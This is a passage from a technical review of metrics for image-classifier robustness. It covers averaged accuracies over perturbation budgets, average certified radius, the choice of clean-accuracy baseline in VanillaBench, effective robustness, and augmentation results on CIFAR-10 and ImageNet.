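Hou and Liu summarise each network by the arithmetic mean of its accuracies at perturbation sizes of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under PGD, TCN has the highest mean, 74.66%. Plain adversarial training at 8/255 has a mean of 69.79%, and NuAT, another form of adversarial training, has 69.65%. Although these two means are nearly equal, plain adversarial training has higher clean accuracy than NuAT (84.07% against 80.23%) and lower accuracy at 8/255 (43.10% against 46.18%).

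A weak attack also inflates a mean over budgets. With the wide ResNet, TCN's mean under PGD is 76.2%, compared with 73.6% for plain adversarial training at 4/255. Under AutoAttack the order reverses, with TCN at 66.8% and plain adversarial training at 69.9%.

The spacing of the budgets matters too. Three of the five are at or below 2/255, so small budgets carry most of the weight. An alternative is to join the five points by straight lines and divide the area under the curve by its width, which gives the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 8/255. For the ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack, the two methods give:

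| Summary | TCN | Plain adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five accuracies | **66.4%** | 65.2% |
| Average accuracy from the area under the curve | 57.1% | **57.2%** |

Both rows use the same measurements, but TCN leads by about a point if every listed budget counts equally and has no lead if every interval counts in proportion to its width. The better choice of weighting depends on which budgets an attacker is likely to use.

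Bunzel avoids combining the loss of clean accuracy with robust accuracy, arguing that any single number hides information. That is a good reason to print both accuracies beside any score. Someone who can justify the weights can still use a weighted score, since choosing one network to use requires weighing the two accuracies somehow.

### Average certified radius

Papers on certified robustness have a single score of their own. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the test images' certified radii $R_i$, with zero for every image that the classifier mislabels:

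$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i = \int_0^\infty \text{certified accuracy at radius } r \; dr .$$

The mean certified radius equals the area under the certified accuracy curve because each image counts toward certified accuracy only at radii up to its own. If three images have radii of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.4. Certified accuracy is two thirds up to 0.4 and one third from there to 0.8, so the area under the curve is also 0.4.

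ACR doesn't require choosing a budget, but a few easy images can dominate it. In randomised smoothing, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, where $q$ is the share of noisy copies given the winning label, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 on a difficult image increases its radius from 0 to 0.13. Raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 1.16 to 1.55, which adds three times as much to the average even though the image was already safe from any perturbation shorter than 1.16.

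A classifier can therefore have a higher ACR and much lower accuracy. Suppose that classifier A labels all of 100 images correctly with $q = 0.8$, so each has a radius of 0.42. Classifier B mislabels 60 images and gives the other 40 the largest radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify, which is 1.23. Their results are:

| | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | ACR |
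|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Classifier B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.49 |

In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, and no perturbation ever changes its answer. Its true average certified radius (ACR) is therefore infinite, although the measured value would be limited by the finite number of noisy copies used to estimate it.

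ACR can also hide the fact that two methods' certified-accuracy curves cross. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues, smoothing with adversarial training has higher certified accuracy than an ensemble at a radius of 0.25 (81.0% compared with 67.0%), but the ensemble has higher certified accuracy at 0.5 (60.2% compared with 54.4%). If the published points are joined by straight lines, the areas under the curves up to a radius of 1 are 0.60 and 0.58, which would make the two methods look almost equivalent. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a few fixed radii describe the methods much better than ACR alone.

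### A minimal reporting table

A useful report has to identify the network, the data and the attack, and include enough results for others to compare the network with different ones. RobustBench's public record for the network by Rice and colleagues contains much of this information. The margins of error in the table below account only for the random choice of test images.

| Item | Network by Rice and colleagues (2020) |
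|---|---|
| Architecture | WideResNet-34-20 |
| Networks run per prediction | One, once |
| Additional training data | None |
| Test set | CIFAR-10, 10,000 images |
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 85.34% (±0.7 points) |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 53.42% (±1.0 points) |
| Boundary error | 31.92 points |
| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 58% |
| Robust accuracy at other budgets | Not in the record |
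| How the researchers chose the checkpoint | Not in the record |
| Spread over repeated training runs | Not in the record |
| Clean accuracy of the same network with standard training | Not in the record |

Robust accuracy at two or three other perturbation budgets would show whether this network and a competing one change rank. For a new training method, the table needs a row for each of several values of the setting that balances clean and robust accuracy. For a method with certificates, it also needs certified accuracy at fixed radii. The rule for choosing the checkpoint is particularly important for this network because Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy falls late in training.

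## Which baseline the accuracy loss is counted against

RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 85.34% for the network by Rice and colleagues, but doesn't list the clean accuracy of the same network with standard training. Calculating the loss requires a second model for comparison. The loss is 14.2 points against the best published CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and about 10.7 points against an ordinary wide ResNet, which reaches about 96.0%.

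In July 2026, Bunzel published VanillaBench to supply the missing comparisons. He computed the accuracy gap for each of 186 robust models on RobustBench, using several choices of reference model. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus the reference model's.

### Four choices of reference model

Most of the reference values come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. The main choices are:

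- the highest clean accuracy listed for the dataset;
- the median of the listed accuracies;
- the highest accuracy published up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
- the accuracy of the same architecture, or a similar one, with standard training.

The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, with losses shown as negative.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to best of the same year | Gap to same architecture |
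|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 |

The accuracy gap to the best model is the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier, because they could use the best model instead. But it includes the effect of every other difference between the two networks, such as size and training data. The gap to the same architecture with standard training is closer to the accuracy lost to robust training itself, and it is roughly half to two thirds as large.

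On ImageNet, using the best listed accuracy as the baseline instead of the median changes the measured loss almost as much as changing the architecture does. The 105 listed accuracies range from 38.1%, for a model trained on very few examples, to 91.0%. Their median is 82.6%, which is 8.4 points below the best. On CIFAR-10, the median is 98.9%, only 0.6 points below the best.

Comparing robust models with the best standard model of the same year changes the measured loss little, because standard classifiers had nearly reached their current accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2019. The exception is the first year, 2018, when the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 had a mean clean accuracy of 87.14% and the best standard model had 93.57%, a gap of 6.4 points. In 2019 the figures were 86.99% and 99.37%, and the gap almost doubled to 12.4 points, although the robust models had barely changed.

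A mean over a leaderboard also includes many older and weaker methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trail the best standard model by 5.85 points on average, about half the mean gap for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust still trail by 21.21 points. The smallest gap to the best model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is −4.27 points. Bunzel credits this result to *MixedNUTS*, but it corresponds to the clean accuracy of the earlier mixture (95.23%).

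The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench shows how far the answer can move for a single network. It is a WideResNet-94-16 modified by MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its gap depends on the reference as follows:

| Reference | Clean accuracy of the reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, also the best up to 2024 | 99.50% | −5.9 |
| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | −5.7 |
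| Median of all listed models | 98.90% | −5.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 96.0% | −2.4 |
| WideResNet-40-8, standard training | 95.34% | −1.7 |

Nobody has published the accuracy of a WideResNet-94-16 with standard training, so the last two rows use smaller models from the same family as baselines. Published figures support a loss of either 1.7 or 5.9 points, depending on the baseline.

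### Which way the flaws push the gap

Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 architectures, but only 90 are direct matches and the other 94 are approximations. For a WideResNet-70-16, for example, he used a WideResNet-40-8. The first number is the depth and the second is the width. The number of weights grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so the WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as its substitute. With standard training, the larger network would probably be more accurate than the substitute, so this substitution makes the loss look too small.

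The averages on CIFAR-10 fit this expectation. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, the mean gap is −7.9 points for the direct matches and −7.3 for the approximate ones. In ℓ2, the mean gaps are −4.0 and −3.1. However, the two groups contain different robust models, so the substitutes may not account for the whole difference.

VanillaBench mistakenly overstates the accuracy loss of the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16. It lists the model's clean accuracy as 75.13%, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That baseline must then be 95.34%, which is the accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. If the baseline were the 80.75% that a WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-100, the loss would be 5.6 points.

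At least one other CIFAR-100 model seems to have the same problem. The lowest clean accuracy on that leaderboard is 53.83%, so the largest matched loss, 34.48 points, requires a reference accuracy of at least 88.3%. Each such error adds about 0.4 points to the mean loss. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore too large. The mean for the ten direct matches, 13.96 points, is safer, though it covers only about a quarter of the models.

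On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 26.5% of the robust models were trained with extra data, as were 23.7% on CIFAR-100. Extra data usually raise clean accuracy, and the matched references were trained without them, so the matched loss looks too small for these models. The loss measured against the best standard model can look too large, because that model may have been trained on far more images than the robust one.

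Bunzel tried to correct for extra training data by recalculating the best accuracy without models that used it, but the figure did not change on any dataset. On ImageNet it is still 91.0%, the score of CoCa, which was trained on images with captions that ImageNet does not include. The correction evidently failed to exclude CoCa, so the corrected gap to the best model still overstates the loss for a robust network trained on ImageNet alone.

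The loss looks too small when the standard model used as the baseline was trained with an old recipe. For the ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used the original published weights even where an improved recipe was available. A similar problem may affect CIFAR-10, where his baseline for a ResNet-18 is 93.02%, about two points below the 95.09% that Hou and Liu obtained with standard training. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 84.07% clean accuracy, a loss of 11.0 points against their own baseline and 9.0 against Bunzel's.

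One model affects the comparison between columns. Its clean accuracy of 44.73% is the lowest on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255, but the largest matched loss there is only 15.76 points, so it must be one of the two models without a match. Also leaving it out of the mean gap to the best model would change that mean from −12.0 to −11.6.

Two robust models appear to beat their matched references in clean accuracy, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result depends on an approximate match, since every direct match on that leaderboard shows a loss. The ImageNet difference is about 20 of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses, well within sampling error. Croce and colleagues also found that changing software versions could shift a model's clean accuracy on those images by up to 0.16 points.

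Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, which are the more reliable source. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy above 64%, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another caption gives a reference accuracy of 93.58% for ImageNet, which is higher than any accuracy in the tables. Using it would add 2.6 points to the loss.

### Training the same network both ways

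A direct measurement would avoid most of these problems. One team would train the same architecture with standard training and with robust training, using the same images and the same amount of computation, and repeat each from several random initializations. The team would tune both procedures with equal care, because a badly tuned standard model makes the accuracy loss look too small.

A few training runs are enough to measure a loss of several points. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports a mean clean accuracy of 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, over four runs of an adversarial training method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If accuracy varied as much under standard training, the difference between the two methods' four-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.2 points.

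Matching computation is harder, because adversarial training also has to compute the perturbations. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 1.3 hours even with a fast one-step attack, compared with 0.8 for standard training. A fair comparison could give the standard network more passes through the data or more weights. If either made it more accurate, comparisons with equal passes would understate the accuracy loss.

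No published study clearly meets all these conditions. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) comes close. It trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times from scratch, with and without adversarial training, for 90 passes through the data. It confirmed that robustness came with lower clean accuracy. But the adversarial training used a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255, so the results are little guide to the loss at the usual budget of 4/255.

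*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) covers larger budgets. Its researchers trained standard and adversarial versions of the same ImageNet networks, with these clean accuracies for ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255:

| Network | Standard | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% | 63.46% | 59.63% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
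| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% | 72.05% | 69.10% | 63.86% | 54.53% |

At a budget of 4/255, the ResNet-18 loses 17.3 points and the ResNet-50 loses 11.9. Both losses exceed the mean matched loss of 8.5 points in VanillaBench, which includes newer and more accurate architectures. From the smallest budget to the largest, clean accuracy also falls less in larger networks, by 24.0 points for the ResNet-18, 19.2 for the ResNet-50 and 15.0 for a ResNet-50 twice as wide.

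The loss almost disappears at very small ℓ2 budgets. At the three smallest budgets, the ResNet-50 stays within about 0.2 points of its standard version's accuracy, and at the smallest, the ResNet-18 is 0.1 points more accurate than its standard version. Each result comes from a single network, so differences this small could be chance.

Even in a matched comparison, the accuracy gap also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few, particularly on MNIST. With enough images, the standard network was more accurate. The gap measured in a matched comparison therefore describes one combination of network, dataset and budget.

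### Effective robustness

The choice of baseline also matters when the test images change. A classifier trained on one collection of photographs usually makes more mistakes on another, even when nobody has tampered with the images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied such changes with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that models with higher clean accuracy were usually more accurate on the new images too, so a high score on those images may not reflect special robustness.

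They therefore subtract the accuracy that clean accuracy alone would predict. If $A$ is a model's clean accuracy, $A'$ its accuracy on the new images and $h(A)$ the predicted value, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = A' - h(A).$$

$h$ comes from a straight line fitted to the results of 78 standard models, after converting each accuracy $A$ to $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

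One example is NoisyStudent, a large network trained with an additional 300 million images. The line predicts that a model with its clean accuracy will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so

$$\text{effective robustness} = (A - 7.5) - (A - 8.6) = 1.1 \text{ points}.$$

A model with positive effective robustness is more accurate on the new images than its clean accuracy predicts, but it is not necessarily the better choice. A method that lowers clean accuracy also lowers the predicted accuracy, which makes the prediction easier to exceed. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy of the same model without the robustness method.

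Adversarially trained networks can have good effective robustness but poor relative robustness. One test uses groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and counts a model as correct only if it labels every frame in a group correctly. On one such dataset, robust versions of a ResNet-50 had a mean effective robustness of +4.3 points and a mean relative robustness of −8.5. If the standard ResNet-50 lies on the line that predicts accuracy on these frames from clean accuracy, the lower clean accuracy of the robust versions predicts a fall of 12.8 points. The robust versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the standard network on these frames, a smaller fall than predicted.

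One exception is an adversarially trained network that had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. But across the models not trained in the standard way, resistance to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks was practically uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

### Augmentations that raise both accuracies

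Some training methods improve accuracy on corrupted images without reducing clean accuracy. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over all of them. No attacker searches for the worst change to each image, so high corruption accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy.

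Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in several ways on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. AugMix is an augmentation method, which means it alters the training images. It applies simple operations such as rotations and colour changes, then blends the results. Its stronger version also penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original and altered copies of an image.

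| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, small ℓ∞ budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, small ℓ2 budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 52.3% |
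| AugMix with the penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

On ImageNet-100, AugMix with the penalty raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points and corruption accuracy by 11.8. On CIFAR-10 it raises corruption accuracy by 14.0 points and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the gain.

The results in the adversarial rows depend on choosing the budget carefully. On CIFAR-10, training at 1/255 in ℓ∞ gave 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below standard training. Kireev and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets. Earlier researchers tested publicly available robust models without adjusting the budget, and many concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions.

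Adversarial images can serve as an augmentation. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that training one architecture on clean and adversarial images together raised its accuracy from 82.64% to 83.36% on ImageNet and from 64.45% to 69.54% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07% with a budget of 2/255. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the network's "clean mode", a setting for unaltered images, so they do not show that one fixed classifier can both reach this clean accuracy and resist attacks.

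Gains on a corruption benchmark may also depend on how closely the augmentation resembles the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie designed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten whose effects on a network's internal features were least like those of the existing ones. They set the severity so that the old and new sets would be equally hard for a network with ordinary training. They then tested AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each training image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) had reported that Patch Gaussian raised both clean and corruption accuracy.

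| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New CIFAR-10 corruptions | ImageNet-C | New ImageNet corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 72.9% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | 50.7% | 43.4% |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. The results are averages over five training runs on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10, and the drops are much larger than the variation between runs. Mintun and colleagues recommend reserving a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers reserve test images.
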